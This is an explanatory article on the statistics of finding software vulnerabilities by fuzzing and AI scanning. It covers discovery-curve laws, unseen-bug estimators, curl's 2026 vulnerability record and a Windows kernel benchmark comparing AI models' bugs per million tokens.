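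The coverage figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coverage data run only from one machine to eight. Over such a short range, a square-root curve would score about 98 percent on the same test. Over the 256-fold range of the vulnerability data, it would score just under 90 percent, so those data do favor a logarithm. However, LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, and each program in the test suite contributed one known vulnerability. The bug counts therefore show how difficulty varies between programs rather than among the many bugs inside one program.

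AFL's results were more mixed. The number of inputs added to the pool followed a straight line in three of the six programs and grew more slowly in the other three. In the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than eight. In the 90-day campaign on libxml2, a library for reading XML files, coverage unexpectedly began growing faster partway through and then followed a new straight line. Böhme and Falk had also removed the sample inputs that OSS-Fuzz projects supply, because LibFuzzer often stalled early when it used them. The law therefore describes campaigns that start from scratch. Additional machines may find even less in a program that people have already fuzzed for years.

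### Where the exponential cost comes from

An invented program shows why the cost can double with each bug. Suppose that in an hour, one machine has a 1/2 chance of finding the first bug, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. By Miller's general formula, the number of bugs that M machines can expect to find in an hour is the sum, over all k, of

1 − (1 − 2^(−k))^M.

Doubling the machines gives each bug almost exactly the chance of being found that the next easier bug had before, because (1 − 2^(−(k+1)))^(2M) and (1 − 2^(−k))^M are both close to e^(−M/2^k). The chances all shift to the next harder bug, and the machines are nearly certain to find the easiest one, so each doubling adds about one bug to the number found. If the first bug costs a dollar, the twenty-first costs about a million dollars.

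For any single bug, the chance of discovery at first rises almost in proportion to the number of machines. It reaches 63 percent when the machines together would trigger the bug once on average, and then levels off. Böhme and Falk saw the same pattern in their campaigns. They also simulated programs with up to 1,000 bugs whose chances of discovery were spread evenly across 32 successive halvings. The number of bugs found grew linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines when a program had 1,000 bugs, but not when it had only one.

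The result depends on how difficulty is distributed among the bugs. Suppose instead that one machine's hourly chances of finding them are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. In an hour, M machines then find most of the bugs whose chances are well above 1/M, and the number of such bugs grows as the square root of M.

| Machines | Expected finds, chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Expected finds, chances 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … |
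|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 6.3 | 12.7 |
| 256 | 8.3 | 26.9 |
| 1,024 | 10.3 | 55.2 |

The two programs look much alike up to 16 machines. Going from 1,024 machines to 4,096 would add two bugs in the first program and about 57 in the second. The second is Miller's power-law case with an exponent α of 2. The number of bugs found grows as M^(1/α), so the number of machines needed to find the next bug rises far more slowly than by doubling every time. Böhme and Falk also call their simulated distribution a power law, but it describes how many bugs have each chance of being found. When their bugs are ranked from easiest to hardest to find, each is about half as likely to turn up as the one before.

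They apply their law to a hypothetical case where Google uses 100 times as many fuzzing machines and finds five more critical bugs in a month. They estimate that someone with twice as many machines again would have about a 15 percent chance or less of finding another. The chance is higher if the number of bugs found rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so each doubling yields 0.75 of a bug on average, which gives roughly an even chance of finding at least one.

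### Measured spreads of difficulty

In 2016, two researchers tried to measure the spread directly. They used a blackbox fuzzer that makes random changes to sample files, which avoids the problem of the growing pool. In 60,000 runs on Linux programs, they recorded about 4,000 crashes from 363 distinct bugs. In all six programs with more than 20 bugs, a few bugs caused a large share of the crashes and most caused only a handful.

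They assumed that the chance of triggering a bug falls as a power of its rank, and estimated the exponent α as 2.21 for the video tool ffmpeg and 3.53 for the image tool jpegtran. Finding twice as many bugs then takes 2^α times as many runs, or 4.6 times as many for ffmpeg and 11.6 for jpegtran. Between the twentieth bug and the fortieth, the number of runs needed to find the next bug rises about 2.3-fold for ffmpeg and 5.8-fold for jpegtran. If that number doubled with every bug, it would rise about a millionfold over the same range.

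These exponents do not establish which of the two laws is correct. The researchers knew each bug's rank only among the bugs they had found, so they could neither estimate α by the standard methods nor test the fit against other distributions. Instead, they chose the α whose simulated campaigns ended with the same number of distinct bugs as the real ones. The model's curves followed the real ones closely in five of the six programs, but the choice of α guaranteed that they would end near the real totals.

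The same experiment also tested whether rarely triggered bugs were less dangerous, using an automatic tool to rate how likely an attacker could exploit each bug. Rarely triggered bugs did not get lower ratings, and in the document viewer xpdf, the only program with a statistically significant correlation, they got slightly higher ones. Bugs found late may therefore matter as much as those found early, although such automatic ratings are rough.

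A data scientist at Microsoft avoided choosing a spread at all in Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014). The resulting formula has the same form as Miller's sum, with the bugs grouped into a few levels of difficulty:

U(N) = a₁(1 − e^(−p₁N)) + a₂(1 − e^(−p₂N)) + …

Here U is the number of bugs found after N inputs, and aᵢ is the number of bugs that each have probability pᵢ of turning up per input. With one level, the formula is the Goel-Okumoto curve, and it fitted and extrapolated real fuzzing data reasonably well. With three levels, the fit was almost perfect. The post gives no measures of fit, and a close fit is not surprising because three levels have six adjustable numbers. The close fit also isn't evidence against the logarithm or the power law, since a few exponentials with well-separated rates can approximate either over a limited range.

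Long forecasts fail because a curve can flatten while many harder bugs remain, as in the earlier example with bands of difficulty. Microsoft Research concludes that no method of extrapolation can avoid this problem. Statistical estimators of unseen bugs can use the finds that have turned up only once, but they have no data on a class of bugs that has produced no finds.

Microsoft Research recounts that in 2008, three Microsoft engineers analyzed fuzzing results for more than 250 Windows Vista parsers, the components that read files and other input. About 500,000 inputs were enough to crash most of the parsers that crashed at all. The engineers then ran one fuzzer for 27 million inputs, and it was still finding new bugs.

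A company can decide when to stop fuzzing without knowing the whole curve. Microsoft Research recommends continuing until the cost of finding and handling the next bug exceeds the cost of a vulnerability in released software multiplied by the chance that someone finds or exploits it. The shape of the curve determines how much the stopping point depends on the company's estimate of that expected harm. If each bug costs twice as much to find and handle as the last, a company that raises its estimate tenfold should look for only three or four more bugs. If the number of bugs found grows as the square root of effort, it should look for about ten times as many.

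### When the code keeps changing

Most projects in OSS-Fuzz keep adding code, so their bug counts combine bugs that predate the fuzzing with bugs introduced later. *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (Zhu and Böhme, 2021) examined about 23,000 bugs and traced 77 percent of them to the code changes that introduced them. That share rose from 20 percent for a project's first bug to 92 percent after a few hundred. A project that joined OSS-Fuzz usually produced two or three bug reports a day at first and later settled at three or four a week. The initial burst was mostly older bugs, and the steady flow came mostly from new code, much as Faghani's equation predicts for a fast searcher.

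*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36 percent of projects, and the second did in 20 percent. The share fell below 5 percent by the 26th session and then stayed near 2.2 percent for more than two thousand sessions. Most projects ran one session a day, so at that rate a typical project found a bug about every six or seven weeks.

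That is far slower than three or four reports a week. Part of the gap arises because Shirai and colleagues counted sessions that found at least one bug, not individual bugs, and left out reports of bugs that developers had not fixed. The faster rate also probably applies to busier projects. Ding and Le Goues counted 23,907 bugs in 316 projects between May 2016 and October 2020, an average of 76 per project. A project with three or four reports a week would pass that average in about five months.

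Ding and Le Goues found that discoveries within a single project come in repeated bursts separated by quiet periods, even years after the project joined OSS-Fuzz. The total across many projects can still be steady if their bursts come at different times. One reason for the bursts is that OSS-Fuzz gives more machine time to searches that are currently reaching new code, so effort and discoveries rise together. Another is that bugs can hide other bugs. About 11 percent of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz checked for this turned up so often that they kept the fuzzer from testing the code behind them. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix these blocking bugs and four days to fix others. Once developers fix a blocking bug, the fuzzer can suddenly find bugs it could not reach before.

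OSS-Fuzz found most new bugs quickly, with a median of five days from the code change to the report. Ding and Le Goues describe the delays as exponentially distributed, which would suggest bugs of equal difficulty. But they support this with a goodness-of-fit p-value below 10^(−308), which normally means that the data do not fit the distribution. Their medians also suggest that bugs differ in difficulty, with 0.6 days for blocking bugs and 32 days for bugs that make a program hang.

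Even a complete fuzzing record does not show how many vulnerabilities were found over time. More than half of the bugs in this study were of types that mainly make a program crash or run out of time or memory. Only 2 percent were writes outside the intended area of memory, which can let an attacker take control. Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of the 23,907 bugs to a CVE record, although they think many more deserved one.

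### More compute or a better method

Both of Böhme and Falk's laws describe one fuzzer given more machines. Unlike a fuzzer, an AI model reads code, chooses where to look and can change its plan after each result. Those differences alone don't rule out the laws, since LibFuzzer and AFL also adapt to what they find and still roughly followed the logarithm. If someone runs the same model many times from the same starting point, each run has the same chance of finding a given bug, and the earlier derivation applies. It is unknown how that chance varies from bug to bug, and the distribution for a fuzzer is poor evidence about the distribution for a model, because a bug that needs one exact sequence of bytes may be nearly impossible for a fuzzer to find but easy for a model to find by reading the code.

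Bugs found in the same run are less independent than the derivation assumes. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files with one, three, five or nine known vulnerabilities. On C code, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B found 91 percent of the vulnerabilities when each file had one, but only 39 percent when each had nine. If the bugs had been independent, it would have found about eight of the nine, but it found three or four. These models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may be less likely to stop after a few finds. But if the effect persists, fixing the known bugs and running the same model again will find more than a simple curve predicts.

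Choosing where to look can matter more than being able to recognize a bug. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes a test that a researcher named Fort ran within days of Anthropic announcing its Mythos model. When Fort gave small and open-weight models just the function that contained a bug, they often recognized the same bugs. Fort concluded that the advantage lay in the system around the model. However, the test did the hardest part for the models by finding the right function, and it did not measure how many harmless functions they would also flag. If a program has 100,000 functions and a searcher examines them at random, a ranking step that puts the faulty function among the top 1,000 would cut the search a hundredfold, a larger gain than six doublings of compute would give.

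A better method gives a searcher a new discovery curve, whereas spending more on the same method only moves the searcher along the existing one. The simplest improvement makes every trial cheaper, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Zhao, 2026) describes a tool that helps AI agents organize evidence about a suspected vulnerability. On 20 tasks, it cut costs by 18.0 percent for one agent and 23.7 percent for another without lowering their success. On the same budget, the larger saving pays for 31 percent more trials, or about 0.4 of a doubling. If each doubling yields one more bug, that adds less than half a bug.

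Other improvements change which bugs are easy to find. In Böhme's four-character program, recording coverage helps as much as doubling the number of machines nearly 19 times. Microsoft Research argues that difficulty depends more on the fuzzer than on the program, because a new fuzzer written in a few lines of code can find many bugs in software that a sophisticated one seemed to have exhausted. It therefore expects twelve different fuzzers running for a month to find more good bugs than one running for a year. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners who responded to Böhme and Falk, similarly said that better feedback and better ways of changing inputs can cut the cost of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. Böhme and Falk's exponential law therefore limits what more spending can achieve with current methods, but it doesn't limit what future methods can find.

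Public records for 2026 look more like a new curve than movement along an old one. According to *SoK* (2026), a review by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and in Grenoble, reports of severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code were several times as frequent as before. On a logarithmic curve, finding several times as many bugs in the same code with the old methods would take an enormous increase in effort. New methods that make such bugs easier to find are a more plausible explanation, although more people may also have been examining old code.

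AI campaigns often change the method and the budget together, which makes their results hard to place on any curve. *Look Here, Then Decide* cites an OpenAI run that found 948 privilege-escalation bugs in Linux (flaws that let a user gain powers they should not have) for about $1.2 million in API credits, an average of about $1,270 each. If the number of bugs found grew in proportion to spending, the next bug would cost the same. If it grew as the square root of spending, the next bug would cost about $2,500, and on a logarithmic curve it could cost much more. Because a single total fits all three curves, telling them apart would require running the same model with the same tools at several token budgets.

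## curl and the estimate of what earlier scans missed

Running the same search several times shows how often each bug turns up. If every bug appears in every run, another run will probably add little, but if many bugs appear only once, there are probably others that no run found. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many insect species live in a forest from the species they caught only once or twice. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied ecologists' statistics to fuzzing, treating each test input as a captured insect and each distinct behavior of the program as a species. With AI models, each scan can count as one trial and each distinct bug as a species.

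### The chance of finding something new

Suppose ten identical AI scans of a program find 20 real bugs between them. Six of the bugs appear in only one scan, and three appear in exactly two. Write n for the number of trials, f₁ for the number of bugs seen once and f₂ for the number seen twice. The Good-Turing estimator, which goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes, predicts that the next trial will find

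f₁/n

new bugs. In the example this is 6/10, so the eleventh scan should find 0.6 of a new bug on average.

Miller's general formula explains why this works. A bug with probability p per trial appears in exactly one of n trials with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1) over all bugs. A bug is missed in n trials and then found in the next with probability p(1 − p)^n, so the expected number of new bugs in the next trial is the sum of p(1 − p)^n. Each term is smaller by a factor of 1 − p, so the estimator is slightly too high on average. Unlike the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto models, it estimates the slope of the discovery curve without assuming anything about how difficulty varies between bugs.

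Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library, and counted each distinct path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would reach a new path was therefore about seven in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the expected wait for a new path had risen to 15 minutes. AFL displays the time since the last new path, which fell from about 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second, so anyone relying on that display would have concluded that discovery was speeding up.

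The library never crashed during the campaign. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the probability that the next input triggers a bug not yet found. An input that crashed the program on a new path would count as a new species, so the residual risk can't be higher than the chance of reaching a new path. After 24 hours, that upper limit was about eight in ten million. AFL ran 61 million inputs in the second 12 hours, so at the same rate another 12 hours would reach about 47 new paths, and the program might crash on any of them.

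The upper bound is often far too high. When one trial can find several new things at once, the Good-Turing estimate f₁/n is the expected number of new things in the next trial, which can exceed one. Lee and Böhme give the example of a program with a rarely visited branch about 1,000 steps long. When the hundredth run enters the branch, f₁ jumps from 4 to 1,021 and the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their own estimator counts the trials that contain at least one thing seen in no other trial and divides that count by n, which gives 3/100 in the example. On eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

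AI scans need the same correction because one scan can report many bugs. If all six one-off bugs in the example above came from a single scan, the chance that the eleventh scan finds anything new is about one in ten, even though the expected number of new bugs is still 0.6.

### A lower bound on the bugs not yet found

An estimator by the statistician Anne Chao, whose methods ecologists use, gives the smallest number of undiscovered bugs that would be consistent with f₁ and f₂:

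f₀ ≥ f₁²/(2f₂),

where f₀ is the number of bugs that no trial has found. In the ten-scan example this is 36/6, or 6. When there are few trials, the estimate needs a further factor of (n − 1)/n, which lowers it to 5.4. The program therefore probably has at least 25 bugs that such scans could find.

Let x be the average number of times a bug would appear in n trials. If the bug is rare in any one trial, it is missed with probability e^(−x), appears once with probability xe^(−x), and appears twice with probability (x²/2)e^(−x). So f₁/f₀ estimates the average of x among the missed bugs, and 2f₂/f₀ estimates the average of x². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so 2f₂/f₀ must be at least (f₁/f₀)². Rearranging gives Chao's lower bound on f₀. The two sides are equal only when the missed bugs are all equally hard to find.

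When difficulty varies widely, the bound can be far below the true number of undiscovered bugs. The earlier program had ten bugs in each band of difficulty, with the bugs in each band a hundred times harder to find than those in the last. After 1,000 trials, the average values of f₁ and f₂ give a bound of about six undiscovered bugs, while the second and third bands alone still contain 19.

Böhme's libjpeg-turbo campaign shows how unstable the estimate can be for a coverage-guided fuzzer. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice, so the formula gives a total of about 6,370. Twelve hours later it gives about 5,200, although the number of paths that exist can't have changed. After a week AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the second estimate, which is possible because the formula estimates a lower bound.

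A likely cause is AFL's growing pool of saved inputs, which changes the chance of reaching a given path during the campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and develops new estimators to deal with it. The original estimators may be better suited to repeated AI scans, as long as each scan starts with no memory of the others.

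### The overlap of two searches

Capture-recapture needs only two searches. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose one scan finds 30 bugs, a second finds 20, and 12 bugs appear in both. The first scan found 12/20, or 60 percent, of the bugs in the second. If it also found 60 percent of all the bugs, the total is 30/0.6 = 50. In general, with n₁ finds in the first search, n₂ in the second and m in both,

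N = n₁n₂/m.

The two scans found 38 different bugs, so about 12 remain.

The estimate assumes that finding a bug in one search makes it no more or less likely to turn up in the other. This assumption fails when some bugs are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 20 easy bugs, which each scan finds with probability 0.9, and 80 hard ones, which each scan finds with probability 0.1. Each scan finds on average 18 easy bugs and 8 hard ones. Two scans will share about 17 finds, nearly all of them easy, and the formula gives a total of about 40 bugs instead of 100. If the two searches are good at finding different kinds of bugs, the estimate is too high, because they share few finds even when few bugs are left.

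The formula also fails if maintainers fix the bugs from the first search before the second begins, because the overlap is then zero no matter how many bugs the program contains. Maintainers normally do this, so a capture-recapture estimate requires running both searches on the same version of the code.

### False reports in Snyk's benchmark

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, published repeated AI scans that show the counts the estimators need. Their company, Snyk, sells a conventional code analyzer called Snyk Code. They ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models on ten small JavaScript applications, five times each with the same prompt, and compared the results with the 44 findings that Snyk Code produced. The models' additional reports, which matched none of those findings, were distributed as follows:

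| Number of the five scans containing the report | Additional reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 23 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 22 |

Of the 161 additional reports, 80 appeared in only one scan. By the Good-Turing formula, scanning every application once more with every configuration would produce 80/5 = 16 new reports. Chao's formula, with the correction for five trials, gives an estimate of at least 107 reports not yet found.

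But these are estimates of future reports, and many of the reports may be false. Snyk did not check each one. A model that misreads code at random may never repeat the same mistake, so false reports tend to accumulate in f₁, which Chao's formula squares. The number of possible misreadings is also almost unlimited, so the count of distinct reports can keep rising after the real bugs run out. Suppose a reviewer found that only 8 of the 80 one-off reports and 6 of the 24 seen twice were real. The Good-Turing estimate would fall from 16 to 1.6, and Chao's from 107 to about 4.

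Small differences in description also create one-off reports. Tal and colleagues treated two reports as the same only if they gave the same type of flaw, file and line number. A bug that a model places on different lines in two scans therefore counts as two one-off reports.

Discarding every report that fails to recur wouldn't solve the problem, because false reports can recur too. In one application, all 25 model scans reported a database flaw in a function that printed the query without ever contacting a database. In another, all 25 reported a similar flaw that Snyk Code had missed, and Tal and colleagues think it is probably real. Reports seen once or twice most need a human check, because both estimators depend on them.

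The reports that matched Snyk Code's findings were much more consistent from scan to scan. Of 158 such matches, counted separately for each configuration, 134 appeared in all five scans. At most 24 appeared only once, so another round of 50 scans should add no more than about five new matches.

Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched 25 of Snyk Code's findings, all of them in every one of its five scans, and made five additional reports, each in more than one scan. Because nothing appeared in only one scan (f₁ = 0), both estimators predict that further scans will find nothing new. Yet the two Claude Sonnet 4.6 configurations each matched 36 of Snyk Code's findings in the same applications, so Opus had missed at least 11 that another model could find. The matching was lenient, since a report counted if it named the right type of flaw even in the wrong place, and Snyk Code's list may also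 contain mistakes.

### Which bugs every model finds

False reports matter less in a test built from vulnerabilities already known to be real. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) used 95 vulnerabilities that an AI analyzer from their company, AISLE, had found in eight open-source projects, including curl and the encryption library OpenSSL. They gave ten small or inexpensive models the files containing the vulnerabilities and ran each model four times on each case. They then repeated the runs after a model had prepared a briefing on the code. Another model judged the reports and gave credit only when a report matched the known vulnerability's faulty code, cause, conditions of attack and effect.

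The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities in four passes, both with and without the briefing. Each model found between 12 and 20 more vulnerabilities in four passes than in one. In 62 percent of the cases where a model found a vulnerability, it missed the same vulnerability in at least one other pass.

Repeated passes can give a misleading impression of completeness, even when every report is correct. On average, a single pass found 68 percent of what four passes found. If every vulnerability a model could find had the same chance of being found in each pass, that chance would be about 67 percent, and four passes would miss only about 1 percent of them. A model that had found 65 would have about one left to find, but there were 30 more.

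With the briefing, all ten models found the same 21 vulnerabilities, and none of them found 11 others. The programming language accounted for much of the difference:

| Language | Vulnerabilities | Found by the median model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 19.5 | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 16.5 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 14 | 9 |

Simecek and colleagues suggest that in C the evidence for a flaw is often spread across many parts of a program, beyond the files the models received. The number of vulnerabilities that no model found rose from 11 with the briefing to 16 without it. Ten were missed by every model in both conditions.

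Using different models worked better than repeating one. One pass from each of four leading models found 68 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 65 for four passes of GPT-5.6 luna. Twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, while the four GPT-5.6 luna passes cost $128. Even after allowing for each model's overall strength and each vulnerability's difficulty, repeated passes by the same model gave the same result on a given vulnerability more often than independent trials would. Each model seems to keep missing certain vulnerabilities, and running it again does little to find them.

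AISLE sells AI analysis and chose the test cases from its own discoveries, so the results may favor methods like its own. The vulnerabilities were public, so some models may have seen them in training. Giving the models the right files removed much of the work of a real search. The total of 95 includes only flaws that an AI system had already found, so the benchmark has no data on flaws that every AI system has missed.

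### Stenberg's test of age

curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, has unusually good records of its vulnerabilities. It has about 176,000 lines of C, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that there are tens of billions of installations. For each confirmed vulnerability, the project works out when the faulty code entered the program.

In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), a post from April 30, Stenberg proposed using those dates to judge whether curl was running out of flaws. If tools can find nearly everything, they will soon clear out the old flaws, so new finds should be recent mistakes and the rate of bug fixes should fall. Neither the age of curl's vulnerabilities nor its rate of fixes had started to fall, so he concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs. He added that data from one project are very weak statistical evidence.

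The graph in the post was a poor test because it showed the average and median age of all 188 curl vulnerabilities reported by then. If the eight in the April release had all been brand new and the other 180 had an average age of seven years, the overall average would have fallen only to 6.7 years. Plotting the ages of the newest finds separately would show a change much sooner.

Finding old flaws in a program is good evidence that it contains more of them. The June release fixed one that had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Finding only recent flaws would be harder to interpret. If the current tools had already found every old flaw they could, they would turn up only new mistakes, even if many old flaws remained beyond their reach. Stenberg's test can therefore show that a program is not close to running out of flaws,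 but a program could pass it just because the current tools had reached their limit.

### One flaw in May, 22 in October

Stenberg received the first scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model on May 6. Anthropic had initially limited access to Mythos because it was good at finding security flaws. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg wrote that his team had accepted only one, a low-severity flaw. Three of the others were behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report described about 20 bugs in all.

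Three earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg thought the comparison was not entirely fair to Mythos, since the first tools had more and easier bugs to find, and finding new ones was slowly getting harder. But he saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the other tools, and called the excitement about it mainly marketing.

A single scan provides no f₁ or f₂, so the result couldn't show whether curl had few flaws left or Mythos had missed many. The June release suggests that Mythos had missed many. It fixed 18 vulnerabilities, then a record for curl, and SecurityWeek credits a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. A few of the other 17 may not have been in the version Mythos scanned, but the 25-year-old one presumably was.

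The number of reports was also rising. The project had stopped paying for bug reports on February 1 because of junk reports written with AI. But in *High-Quality Chaos*, an April post, Stenberg wrote that the junk had stopped and that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. He wrote that 15 to 16 percent of them were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

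The release notes and the intervals between releases give the following record for 2026:

| Release | Date | Days since previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Rate per four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | April 29 | 49 | 8 | 4.6 |
| 8.21.0 | June 24 | 56 | 18 | 9.0 |
| 8.22.0 | September 2 | 70 | 9 | 3.6 |
| 8.23.0 | October 14 | 42 | 22 | 14.7 |

The maintainers took July off and accepted no vulnerability reports that month, so the first three releases may give the false impression that the search was reaching saturation. The month off may also explain why the rate of ordinary bug fixes was lower for the September release (4.3 a day) than for the April one (5.8). After reports resumed, the project confirmed 22 vulnerabilities for its October release.

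Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that one of the 22 had high severity, a rating the project had given to only two others since 2021. In May he had written that such flaws were rare and that the last one dated from October 2023. The new flaw was serious enough that the team moved the release forward by a few weeks. A researcher at Anthropic had found it with OSS Scanner, the company's new scanner for open-source projects.

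The number of published vulnerabilities soon exceeded forecasts based on the recent rate. Stenberg expected nearly 50 for the year in April and at least 60 in late May. His figures from May and the three later releases add up to about 67 by mid-October. In the meantime, more people were reporting flaws and they had better tools available, so there was no reason for the earlier rate to continue.

### What the next scanner found

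The May results did not indicate how many flaws curl still had. When maintainers fix bugs between searches, a version of capture-recapture can estimate the total from the fall in the number of finds. If two equally good searches find c₁ and then c₂ bugs, the first removed a share 1 − c₂/c₁ of the bugs. Taking 250 fixes from the earlier AI tools and 20 bugs from Mythos gives a share of 92 percent and a total of about 272 bugs, so about two should have remained after the Mythos scan. Assuming 200 or 300 earlier fixes barely changes the number remaining. Yet the next three releases fixed 48 other vulnerabilities, not counting ordinary bugs. Some of the 48 may have entered the code after May, but it is unlikely that nearly all did.

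The calculation fails because the searches were not equally good. An average of several tools over many months is hard to compare with one Mythos scan. The later finds came from many researchers, who rarely named the AI tools they used. OSS Scanner found the most serious of the 48, a high-severity flaw. According to the maintainer of radare2, a toolkit for analyzing compiled programs, the scanner builds a program with a tool that detects memory errors, runs it, produces inputs that reproduce each bug, and checks the findings. He attributes its results to Mythos, the model that had found one vulnerability in curl in May. If OSS Scanner used the same model on curl, it may have found the flaw because of the software around the model. That would be a move to a new discovery curve instead of along the old one, but a single find could also be luck.

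radare2 is an even clearer case. Its maintainer, who writes as pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, had early access to OpenAI's Daybreak tool and fixed all the bugs it found early in the year. The project had also used fuzzing and conventional analyzers for years. OSS Scanner then sent him 372 reports. He could test every one and spotted no false positives. He fixed about 200 in four days.

The 372 finds were not independent, because one report could lead to another four bugs when pancake searched for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. The list eventually grew to about 1,500, including duplicates and problems that would require broader redesign.

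The Good-Turing and Chao estimators predict what the same method would still find, and they give no upper limit on what a stronger method would find. A bug that a method cannot find has a probability of zero in every trial, so it never adds to f₁ or f₂. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers by comparing them to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. Suppose pancake had fixed the bugs Daybreak found, then run it ten more times and found nothing. Good-Turing would have put the expected yield of an eleventh run at zero, and Chao's formula would have provided no evidence that any bugs were left. Both results could have been correct for Daybreak while 372 reports from a different system were still to come.

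Running both systems on the version of radare2 from before the Daybreak fixes would show how much their findings overlap. If OSS Scanner found nearly all of the bugs Daybreak found, along with its own, it would be the stronger tool. If it missed many of them, the two tools would be missing different bugs, and a third tool would probably find some that both had missed.

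## Windows kernel drivers and bugs found per million tokens

The curl and radare2 records come from searches of different sizes, on code that maintainers were fixing in the meantime. DeepBinary, a benchmark that researchers at the University of Illinois released in November 2026, avoids both problems by giving each AI model the same budget to search the same build of Windows. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of bugs that each of seven models had reported after one, two and three million tokens per campaign.

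### How DeepBinary counts a bug

The targets are twelve parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in the build that Microsoft released on December 9, 2025. Most are drivers, such as those that read file systems or handle network traffic. Microsoft does not publish their source code, so the models work from the compiled programs.

In each campaign, a model gets one target, a disassembler (which turns machine code back into readable instructions), a debugger for inspecting the running kernel, and a virtual machine for testing its ideas. The model is asked for every distinct crash and given no hint about where to look. It has no internet access, and the software around it keeps it working until it has written three million tokens, including its reasoning.

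For each bug, the model must submit a program that crashes the kernel and an explanation of the cause. An automated judge runs the program on four fresh pairs of virtual machines. GPT-6 Sol then checks the explanation against the recorded crashes and merges reports that a single minimal fix would resolve. Because GPT-6 Sol is also one of the seven models being compared, Kim and colleagues tested it on 30 real crashes paired with deliberately wrong explanations, and it rejected all 30 explanations. Human reviewers later corrected 10 of its 334 verdicts in the main comparison.

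Merging reports by cause greatly affects the count. In another test, the judge received 48 crashes from ten known bugs and identified all the duplicates. Grouping the same crashes by the chain of function calls that led to each one, as fuzzing researchers usually do, would have given a count of 20 bugs. A discovery curve based on call chains could therefore keep rising after a model had stopped finding new bugs.

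### What each million tokens yielded

The seven models submitted 334 reports in 84 campaigns, and 248 of the reports described a valid bug that the same model had not already reported on that target. Precision in the table is the share of reports that met this standard. A million tokens here means a million per campaign, or twelve million per model across the twelve targets.

| Model | Bugs in first two million tokens | Bugs in third million | Total | Precision | Token cost | Cost per bug |
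|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 | 43 | 116 | 84% | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 14 | 56 | 86% | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 1 | 25 | 60% | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 2 | 19 | 79% | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 47% | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 50% | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | 4 | 57% | $92 | $23 |

DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are open-weight models. The costs cover tokens at list price but not the virtual machines or the judge. Up to 27 of the 248 finds might reflect memory instead of analysis, because Microsoft may have published the fix before the model's training ended.

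The average cost per bug is a poor guide to the cost of the next one. At DeepSeek's average of $11 a bug, 116 bugs would cost less than $1,300, but DeepSeek had almost stopped finding bugs. Assuming its cost was spread evenly across tokens, its third million tokens yielded two bugs for about $70, or $35 each. Sol's third million cost about $33 a bug, while Grok's cost nearly $1,400 and yielded one bug.

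The number of bugs also doesn't measure how serious they are. Kim and colleagues valued each bug at the maximum that Microsoft's reward program offers for its type, from $500 for a simple crash to $8,000 for a flaw that gives a local user higher privileges. By that measure, DeepSeek's 19 bugs were worth $68,000 and Grok's 25 were worth $57,500.

### Forecasting the third million from the first two

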